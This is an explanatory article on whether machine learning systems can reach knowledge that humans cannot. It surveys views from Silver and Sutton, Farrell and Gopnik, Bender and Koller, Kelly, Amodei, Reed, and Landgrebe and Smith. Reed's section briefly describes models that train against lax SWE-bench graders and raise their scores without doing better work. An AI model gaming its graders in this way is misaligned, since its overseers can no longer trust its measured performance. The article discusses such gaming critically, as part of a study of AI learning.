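# Whether AI systems can acquire knowledge by routes unavailable to humans

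## What counts as a route to knowledge that humans lack

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. These programs now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and find mathematical proofs. Much of what they have learned comes from people, because engineers train many of them on human data, meaning text, images, games, labels or ratings that people produced. Some of it comes from other sources. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether machines can use those sources to gain knowledge that people could not have discovered, and about how far such learning can go before it needs new observations of the world.

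A route to knowledge is the whole process by which a learner comes to know something: the data it gets, the signals it uses in that data, how it learns from them, and how it passes on the result. Different routes can lead to the same fact. A birdwatcher can identify a warbler from its song, and a geneticist can identify it from a blood sample. So an AI system can take an unfamiliar route and still learn only what people already know.

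### How machines learn

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph turned into numbers, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cow. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes training as selecting one function from the enormous family that the model's design makes possible.

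The usual way of picking is gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. The computer works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round is

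$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per parameter. After a great many rounds the errors shrink. Anything that lowers the loss will do, whether or not it has to do with the reason an answer is right. The measurable patterns in the input that the model ends up using are its features: the outline of a cow, say, or the green of the grass under it. Engineers mostly do not choose these. Gradient descent finds them.

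Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their training from predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and the same method works on any sequence, including a list of planetary positions.

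Reinforcement learning can train a model without giving it correct answers to copy. The model acts, a number called the reward measures how well the action went, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings, a measured effect in the world, or a verifier. A verifier is a procedure that checks answers automatically, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, or a program's tests. Verifiers matter to the dispute because they can confirm an answer that no person has produced. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites automated searches for formal proofs that resolved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

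All of this happens on training data, which may differ from the data a model is later used on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to spot breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue slides from one Dutch hospital, and then tested it on slides from another hospital that prepared and stained its tissue differently. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second, so this mild shift reduced its performance only slightly.

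### The four parts of a route

Routes to knowledge can differ in where their data come from. Johannes Kepler used observations of one solar system, most of them made by Tycho Brahe, to work out that planets move in ellipses. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets in ten million solar systems and trained a model on the resulting 20 billion tokens. A person reading one token a second without sleep would need more than 600 years to finish them. This dataset was far larger than Kepler's, but it contained no physics that people lacked, because the simulator used Newton's laws. Machines can also generate their own data, as the program AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself.

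Two learners can use different signals in the same data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that rely on high-frequency patterns, which are very fine variations from pixel to pixel that are almost invisible to the human eye. A person and a network may therefore both label a photograph correctly using quite different features of it. Similarly, models that read chest X-rays pick up information that radiologists do not see on the same film.

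People may have the advantage in how they learn. Einstein arrived at general relativity under constraints that did not come from a dataset, such as the equivalence principle (roughly, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable). Pizzochero and Ratti contrast this with machine learning models, whose built-in constraints are generic and unrelated to the subject matter, so a model's output for a new input depends almost entirely on patterns in its training data. This seems right for a network that starts from random numbers and is trained only on tissue slides, but it is less clear for a language model trained on physics textbooks, which include such principles.

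Routes to knowledge also differ in how their results are passed on. People share what they know through words, diagrams and practice, and each recipient has to learn it again. A community can still know more than any of its members. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) note in *The end of science?* that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, yet the scientific community does. A machine's parameters are a file, and anyone who copies the file has a second machine with everything the original learned, but the file does not state that knowledge in a form a person could read. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* that a mathematical theory can carry understanding between agents who share a set of concepts, however different they are inside. They point out that scientists do not have to submit recordings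 of their brain activity along with a theory.

### Three strengths of "unavailable"

A route to knowledge can be unlike any that people take and still be available to them. The claim that a machine's route is unavailable to humans can have any of three strengths.

In the weakest sense, humans lack a route to knowledge when it is too slow or too large for a person. The 600 years of planetary positions are out of reach only in this sense. A person could understand everything in them, and a big enough team of clerks could work through them.

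A stronger claim is that people cannot take the route with their senses or memory alone, though they can with instruments. People cannot see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, and nobody can model the climate in their head. But as Boudry and colleagues stress, detectors translate such signals into a form that human senses can take in, and writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way. Whether people are "closed" to ultraviolet therefore depends on whether detectors count as part of their abilities. Many arguments about AI depend on the same choice. If a trained model is an instrument, like a microscope, then nearly anything it detects is immediately available to people.

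The strongest claim is that some knowledge is closed to humans in principle, so that no instrument, amount of time or collaboration would help. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", holds that how mind and brain are related is closed to us in this way. Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite mind has a fixed structure, so there must be thoughts it cannot think. If Fodor is right, machines have such limits too, though perhaps not in the same places. Boudry and colleagues reply that these arguments confuse being unable to represent something accurately with being unable to picture it. Mathematicians, for example, can count the faces of a four-dimensional cube without being able to imagine one. Boudry and colleagues add that tools for extending the mind can be combined with no obvious limit, so anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should show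 that no combination of them would help. That is a fair demand, but it shifts the burden of proof and does not show that there are no such limits.

Closure in principle is hard to state when applied to machines. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who used the term *machine knowledge*, held that computers build their own internal representations, which give them a point of view on nature that people may be unable to understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) objects that Humphreys never explains what the human point of view is. Without that explanation, it is difficult to tell a perspective that people cannot share from one that nobody has translated yet. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) observes that the usual accounts attribute the opacity of computer methods to limits of the user, such as poor technical skill, bad practice or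 the user's nature. Skill and practice can improve, so only the user's nature could support a claim of closure in principle.

The debate is usually about the middle claim. The experiments compare machines with unaided people, or with people using the tools they had before. Whether better tools, including the machines themselves, close the gap is still disputed. Some writers go on to discuss alien minds and permanent mysteries, which requires a separate argument.

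### Three tests of knowledge

Some researchers would not call what AI systems learn "knowledge". In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) compare how people and language models arrive at judgments and find seven differences, including in grounding, experience and causal reasoning. They conclude that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs. One can set aside whether a machine believes anything and ask what its learning is useful for. This gives three tests, each harder than the one before: reliable prediction on data like the training data, prediction that stays reliable when conditions change, and an explanation that one can state.

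A model can predict orbits accurately without having learned the law that governs them. The model of Vafa and colleagues predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's laws both yielded Kepler's ellipses and applied to problems unrelated to orbits. To test whether the model had made the same step from Kepler to Newton, the researchers trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from Newton's law. Given 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to extract the law its outputs implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five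 different laws. None was Newton's, in which force grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, and three left out distance completely. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

So a system can pass the test of reliable prediction almost perfectly and fail the other two. The particular design may explain some of this. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes in a simplified version of the problem. They gave the network continuous coordinates, where Vafa's team had divided space into 7,000 bins per axis. They added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from compounding, and they varied how many past positions the network could see. When it could see 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the geometry of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998)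 and the force only roughly (about 0.9). When it could see two, they encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) and the geometry only roughly.

The "Keplerian" network predicted better than the "Newtonian" one, even though only the Newtonian network contained the force law. The Keplerian network fits an ellipse to many points, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The Newtonian network also failed the test of stating an explanation. Liu and colleagues found the force in it only because they knew what to look for, and they concede that the network does not output Newton's equations. Their result does not flatly contradict the earlier one from Vafa and colleagues, who had argued that finding a quantity inside a network does not show that the network uses it on a new task.

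Surviving a change of conditions is a matter of degree. In the two-hospital experiment, Pizzochero and Ratti measured the distance, in the network's encoding, between each patch from the second hospital and the training patches. The typical misclassified patch was nearly twice as far away as the typical correctly classified one. They conclude that most successes of such models on new data rely on patterns already in the training data.

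AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, is the standard example of prediction without explanation. Kaiser and colleagues call its accuracy superhuman but note that it cannot directly contribute a theory of how proteins fold. Animal breeders could also predict traits long before Gregor Mendel had a theory of inheritance, and most people would say that the breeders knew something. It would therefore be unfair to hold the lack of a theory against machines alone.

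### Two things called shortcuts

In the technical literature, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Both features predicted the answer in the training pictures, so the network had no way to determine from them which was intended. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, but lost this ability when the experimenters controlled for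 the smell of the paint.

People also use "shortcut" for something desirable, a way of learning something without the experiments that people needed. One example is a program that predicts the shape of a protein nobody has examined in a laboratory. Whether this gives new knowledge or only a good guess is contested. Sceptics about computer simulation hold that it only draws out what its assumptions and inputs already contained. Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, answer with an imagined system that reconstructs broken pottery after training on scans of many other pots. Nobody gave the system the rules of the pottery style, so it has to extract them from the scans. Khosrowi and Finn argue that its reconstructions may be new evidence for people who could not have made that inference from the same scans. Their argument assumes that the system has already proved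 accurate on pots whose original shape is known, and showing this would be most of the work in practice.

It is clearer to use "shortcut" only for a misleading cue and to call the other sense "learning without new experiments". The two are easy to confuse because a model that appears to have made an experiment unnecessary may only have relied on a misleading cue.

### The questions in dispute

- Do machines use signals that people do not perceive, and do those signals carry real information about the world?
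- When do such signals mislead, and can anyone tell in advance?
- Does copying what one machine has learned into another let machines build up knowledge in a way that people cannot?
- How far can a learner get without human examples, given only a set of rules and a verifier?
- How much can a learner infer from data already at hand before it needs new observations?
- When does a learner have to act in the world and measure what happens?
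- Can people come to understand what a machine has learned, or only check it and use it?

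## Three views on what machines can come to know

Most writers on these questions hold some version of one of three views. The first is that machines do not have to learn the way people do, and will learn more once they stop copying people. The second is that today's systems rearrange what people have already found out. The third is that the world limits every learner, however able, because some facts can be discovered only by acting and waiting for the result.

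### Machines need not learn as people do

David Silver led the research behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they credit human data with giving language models their great breadth, but argue that imitation alone probably cannot make a system superhuman in fields such as mathematics, programming and science.

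Only high-quality data can still improve a strong model, and Silver and Sutton think developers have used up most of it, or soon will. A larger supply would still leave out anything nobody has discovered, such as a new theorem. Having people score a model's answers adds another limit, because the model can only learn to do things that the raters recognise as good.

The standard example comes from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that the experts commenting on the match were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning. If AlphaGo had learned from experts' ratings of its moves, it might well have been trained not to play that one.

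One of the four changes Silver and Sutton propose is for agents to learn over long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations that carry little or nothing over to the next. Their example is a health assistant that follows a person's sleep, exercise and diet for months through a wearable device and adjusts its advice to what it observes. Over that length of time, an agent can take steps that don't help at first, or even do some harm, but help later. A system that aims only to give a good immediate answer can't learn to take such steps.

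Silver and Sutton also want agents to act and observe for themselves. A system that only exchanges text with people learns about the world only from what they write. Agents can already run code and see whether it works, and some operate a computer through the same interface people use. Silver and Sutton imagine a scientific agent that reads environmental sensors, operates a telescope or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. Because such an agent chooses what to try, it might find strategies that would never occur to a person.

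Silver and Sutton's argument probably depends most on their proposal about rewards. A grounded reward is a training signal that measures what an action did in the world, not what a person thought of it beforehand. Suppose an assistant proposes a cake recipe. An expert could judge the recipe by reading it, or somebody could bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. Both signals come from people, but only the report on the taste is grounded. An expert who underrates an unusual recipe will steer the assistant away from it, whereas the person eating the cake may discover that it is good. Silver and Sutton think many quantities in the world could serve as rewards, such as exam results, error rates, energy consumption and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

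Somebody still has to choose which quantities to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest training in two layers. A neural network turns the user's goal into a reward built from measured signals. For example, it might turn a wish to learn Spanish into a reward based on the user's marks in Spanish exams. The agent learns to raise that reward, while feedback on the user's satisfaction corrects the network that defined it. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of learning that no person supervises. Silver and Sutton concede that this does not guarantee that the agent's goals will match the user's.

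The remaining change is to how machines reason. Language models work through hard problems by writing out steps in ordinary language. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for this, and they expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous numbers. They also propose that an agent build a world model to predict the likely consequences of different actions, and plan by comparing them.

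Silver and Sutton think an agent needs contact with the world as well as freedom from human habits of thought. They suggest that an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits in things. If its training material came from 1,000 years ago, it might appeal to God, and if it came from 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics. People had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles to get past each stage. Without similar contact with the world, Silver and Sutton write, even a very sophisticated agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

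They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the main sign that the change has begun. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. Mathematics is a convenient case because the proving system can check the proofs.

Sutton (2019) had made a related argument six years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*, which looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. He describes how researchers repeatedly put their own understanding of a field into a program, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that used far more computation for search or learning. The chess program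 that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern occurred in Go about 20 years later. It had occurred earlier in speech recognition, where statistical methods won a 1970s competition against programs that contained hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

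Sutton calls the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge is satisfying and works in the short term. He advises giving machines the means to make discoveries and leaving out our own discoveries.

It is not obvious whether language models are an example of this lesson or an exception to it. Nobody writes the rules of grammar into them, and *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, counts every neural network, including large language models, as an example. But the text they train on is full of human discoveries. Silver and Sutton emphasise this dependence, and they say that when the field turned to human data, it gave up the ability of programs like AlphaZero to discover their own knowledge.

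Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to put the idea into practice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In a blog post by the chip maker NVIDIA, which is working with the company, Silver says that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans already know. The harder problem, in his view, is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves.

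The company's plan is stricter than the essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write for Sequoia, the investment firm that co-led the company's first funding round. They describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic motor skills to new science through its own experience. It would use no human data and skip pre-training, the stage at which other models absorb huge amounts of text. AlphaProof, by contrast, started from human proofs.

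There are no results to judge it by so far. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026), a forecast from an online service, lists no paper, benchmark result or demonstration as of 14 November 2026. It also reports Silver's prediction, made in an October podcast, that strong evidence would come within a year. A companion forecast, FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026), describes the planned training grounds, which the founders call "crucibles", as large simulated worlds with their own physics and millions of interacting agents. The founders reportedly intend to wait to move into the real world until the simulations give enough evidence that the approach is safe and capable.

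Sutton and his former co-author agree that machines should learn from experience, but they seem to disagree about whether a simulated world can provide it. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need continual updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

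### Today's systems rearrange what people found

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what other people have learned. They think much of the debate is mistaken in treating the models as intelligent agents and asking how clever they are or will become, a question people don't ask about libraries.

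Unlike a library, a large model changes the material it takes in, so Farrell and colleagues also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as passing it on. The price of tin condenses the needs and costs of many strangers into one number. It leaves out nearly all the detail, yet a manufacturer can act on it without knowing why tin has become scarce. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and images into something people can ask questions of, and it also loses detail.

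Farrell and colleagues compare large models to print and markets, which changed what whole societies could know and do, and they expect large models to have similar effects. They deny that the model is a separate mind making discoveries. On their account, a language model gives good medical answers because doctors and researchers did the work and wrote it down.

Gopnik is a psychologist who has long studied how children find things out. In one well-known set of experiments, a box lit up when certain blocks were on it, and children worked out which blocks mattered from what the box did. A language model learning to predict text cannot run such experiments. It gets other people's reports of results, some of which are wrong. Predicting text trains the model to pass on what people say without training it to check whether it is true. Next-token training rewards reproducing common errors as well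 as common truths, because the loss depends only on which word came next.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had argued for a more basic limit with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

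For a while, the octopus's replies pass as B's. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it, a reply like "great idea" will pass, because people say such things about all sorts of inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it cannot work out which arrangement of sticks would keep a bear away.

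Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each match an expression in E with something a speaker could intend to communicate by it, in I. These intentions are about things outside language, such as bears. The octopus only ever receives members of E. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from linguistic form alone cannot learn M, however much of E it sees. They also argue that a learner that saw every Java program on a large code-sharing site, but never the result of running one, could not learn what the programs do. They make an exception for code that comes with tests stating the correct output for given inputs, because the tests connect the code to something outside its form.

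In the main reply, *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, so meaning depends less heavily on a link between words and things. People understand words for things that have never existed, and a person blind from birth can know a great deal about colours. The messages on the cable contain many such relations. If A and B have written for years about sharp things, frightened animals and how far a stick can reach, the octopus might piece together sensible advice about the bear even though it has never seen one.

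This reply could succeed without refuting most of the second view. An octopus that understood every message would know what the islanders know. It might also work out something neither islander had noticed, if A mentioned one fact in spring and B mentioned another in autumn that together implied it. That would be new knowledge, gained only by combining messages. But the octopus could not learn from the cable whether there was a third island unless some message contained evidence about it.

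### The world limits every learner

The third view is that machines, like people, need experiments to learn what nobody has yet recorded. In a 2008 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He was responding to forecasts that a superhuman AI would quickly cure diseases and end ageing. Kelly replied that nobody can cure cancer by thinking about everything already written on it, because much of what one needs to know about cells has not yet been recorded. It has to come from experiments, and those on living things can go no faster than the biological processes they study. He argued that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would likewise still need a particle collider.

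Kelly argues that simulation does not get around this. A simulation of a cell runs faster than the cell only because it leaves something out. To find out whether the omission matters, someone has to compare the simulation with real cells, which still run at their usual speed.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is far more optimistic about the pace, but he accepts much of this reasoning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an approach from economists, who ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. He asks when more intelligence helps with a task and what else the task needs, and he lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves.

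- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at rates that no reasoning can change.
- Some questions need data that do not exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that better reasoning adds little. Even a very powerful AI could not predict the motion of three bodies under gravity much further ahead than people can now.
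- People and institutions impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and plain reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei thinks most of these limits weaken over time because an intelligent system can work around them. It might devise a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal trial, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. He therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Kelly and Amodei agree on the obstacles but disagree about how much intelligence can reduce them.

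Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies the idea to AI companies themselves. He disagrees with the many people in the industry who expect that AI systems, once they can do AI research, will improve one another inside a data centre until they surpass people at everything. He counts Amodei among those who expect other abilities to follow almost trivially from progress in AI research.

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He points to how uneven AI systems are. He says they could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law, and would consistently lose at noughts and crosses. Such gaps would be odd if one general ability lay behind all their skills, and make more sense if models become good at what they have had the chance to practise. He also cites Mechanize, a firm that builds training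 tasks for AI companies, which says an engineer spends a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed allows that reinforcement learning may carry over between tasks better than this suggests, but he would have expected AI companies to have shown this by now.

AI companies do not have the data for most of this practice. The internet contains a lot of writing about most jobs, but it is mostly description, commentary and advice, and rarely a record of the steps someone took to do the job. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. Plenty of strategy advice for it is online, and Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasively about the game but doesn't play it very well, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, because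 a program is itself text, so the files that programmers leave behind are the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks we are still in that position for most tasks.

Reed has two objections to the idea that future systems will need less data. People learn to drive from far fewer examples than a machine needs, so perhaps automated researchers could invent methods that learn as efficiently as people, or more so. Reed doubts that the record supports this hope, since he attributes most past gains in what models achieve per unit of computation to better data, not better algorithms. His main objection, which does not depend on the record, is that many tasks offer close to zero relevant observations to learn from. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each observation. As a rough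 illustration, a learner that gains g from each of n relevant observations gains about g × n in total. Making g a thousand times larger therefore helps enormously when n is small but does nothing when n is zero.

If the automated researchers tried to simulate the missing data, they would need some way to tell whether practice in the simulation was making a model better at the real task. Reed notes that for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that trains against such a grader can raise its score without getting better at the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the essay takes its title from the law. A sealed data centre would seem to approach superintelligence by its own tests, but the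 improvement would not carry over to anything outside.

Reed's deeper objection to simulation, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the relevant facts do not exist until people act. Whether customers want a new product depends on choices they have not yet made and often could not predict. A simulator could reveal their preferences only if it already contained them. Reed takes this idea from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that a central planner could not replace a market because the knowledge the planner needs comes into being only as people buy and sell. He illustrates the problem with his experience of playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make it useless by about the fifth minute.

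Reed also considers whether the data centre might not need to know everything in advance if it could produce a system that learns extremely fast once released, much as a capable person learns a new job. He replies that the researchers would have to choose between many possible learning methods, and could not compare them without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

Reed concludes that superintelligence will probably still come, but through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy, with customers sharing data as they go. An AI company could also build its own factories and offices to get the data, but he thinks this would be slow and expensive too. He acknowledges that parts of his argument are guesses.

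A more radical version holds that the obstacle is permanent. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain adequate models of the open environments in which human intelligence works. Their argument turns on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They give an example, due to Ole Peters, of a process that fails this condition. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round:

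$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a gambler who starts with £100 and has one win and one loss ends up with £90, whichever comes first. Over many rounds the typical growth factor is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

so nearly every individual gambler loses about 5% a round, even as the average across all gamblers rises.

Landgrebe and Smith say that distribution shift is unavoidable wherever human societies and living things are involved, because these keep changing in ways that do not repeat. Low error on past data therefore does not guarantee low error in the future. They acknowledge that the gamble is a simple case, and they think real complex systems are much worse because they lack recurring patterns. People also learn from a changing world, so Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why people can cope when machines cannot. They answer that a human being is itself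 a complex system of this kind, and that no computer model can reproduce its behavior as a whole.

### Where the views agree and where they part

The views conflict less than their slogans do, partly because they are about different things. Farrell and colleagues describe today's large models, Silver and Sutton describe agents they hope to see, and Reed is mostly concerned with how quickly AI can improve in isolation. A person could consistently believe that language models are a cultural technology, that agents with grounded rewards could go further, and that collecting those rewards will take years. Silver and Sutton come close to saying this. They note that a new drug will still need real-world trials however well it is designed, and they suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. Silver's "easier problem", building systems that know what people already know,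 also resembles what Farrell and colleagues think large models do.

They also agree that a learner with only human writing, and no way to check it, will not get far past what people know. Silver and Sutton would add feedback from measured consequences, and Reed would add feedback from customers. The children in Gopnik's work can check their ideas against a box that lights up. Landgrebe and Smith, however, think no amount of such feedback would be enough.

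The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts. One is whether training with rewards gives a model abilities that were not already in its human data. If it does, the cultural-technology view is true of models that only predict text but not of systems with this further training. The question is hard to settle because a new proof also rearranges known steps, yet people usually still credit the mathematician who finds it with a discovery.

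Another question is how much of the world a set of rules or a simulation can replace. In Go and formal proof the rules are complete, so a machine can practise entirely inside a computer. Reed thinks commerce and politics are nothing like this. Ineffable Intelligence is betting that systems can learn abilities in simulated worlds that matter outside them. For this to work, skills must also carry over from one setting to another much better than Reed believes they do. If a system trained only in such worlds did well at an unfamiliar practical task, that would be strong evidence against his view.

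People also disagree about how much more can be learned from existing data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has claimed that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If he is even partly right, then Reed's n is larger than it looks, because data about one thing contain a great deal of information about others. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argue that when new observations are unavoidable, a much better reasoner could get by with far fewer and faster experiments than people use.

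Finally, Silver and Sutton expect machines to reason in non-human ways, and they warn that this may make the machines harder to interpret. Other researchers think that all good learners converge on similar representations of the world. If they are right, a machine's discoveries may not stay unfamiliar to people for long.

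## Signals in data that people do not perceive

A machine could get a reliable answer by combining many cues that are each too weak for a person to notice. Suppose a photograph contains 1,001 cues to whether it shows a cat or a dog, each cue is right 55% of the time, and the cues err independently. A person who tested one cue on 100 photographs would find it right about 55 times on average. A coin toss would do at least that well in 18% of such tests, so the person would have little reason to think the cue meant anything. But a majority vote of all 1,001 cues would be right about 99.9% of the time.

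The average number of correct votes is 1,001 × 0.55, or about 551, and a majority takes 501. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average, is

$$\sqrt{1001 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 15.7$$

The vote is wrong only when the count falls more than three standard deviations below its average, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand photographs.

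The figure of 99.9% depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the cues come in 11 groups of 91, and that all the cues in a group are always right or wrong together. There are then really only 11 votes, and the majority is right just 63% of the time. Weaker dependence also does a lot of damage. If r is the correlation between any two cues' mistakes, then n cues are worth about as much as

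$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With r at only 0.01, the 1,001 cues are worth 91, and the vote is right about 83% of the time. With r at 0.1 they are worth about 10, and accuracy falls to about 62%. More cues would hardly help, because at r = 0.01 even a million of them would be worth fewer than 100.

Cues in real images surely overlap, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Only experiments can show how much a network gains from them. But the calculation suggests why a network might find what a person misses. Training adjusts the weight on every cue at once, using many examples. Over 10,000 photographs, chance typically shifts a cue's measured accuracy by only half a percentage point, so a cue that is right 55% of the time is easy to distinguish from guessing.

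### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a network may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat after pixel changes too small for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from real patterns in the data, which networks use and people do not perceive. Researchers had previously treated such errors mostly as flaws in the network.

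They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class, so its average measures how closely the feature tracks the label. A cue that votes +1 or −1 and is right 55% of the time scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

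A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still tracks the label after an adversary has altered every input in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here δ is the alteration, Δ(x) is the set of permitted alterations, such as all those below a certain size, and "inf" means the lowest value they can produce. Suppose a feature's usefulness is 0.10 and the adversary can always lower y · f(x) by 0.30. That leaves −0.20, so the feature now points to the wrong class. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

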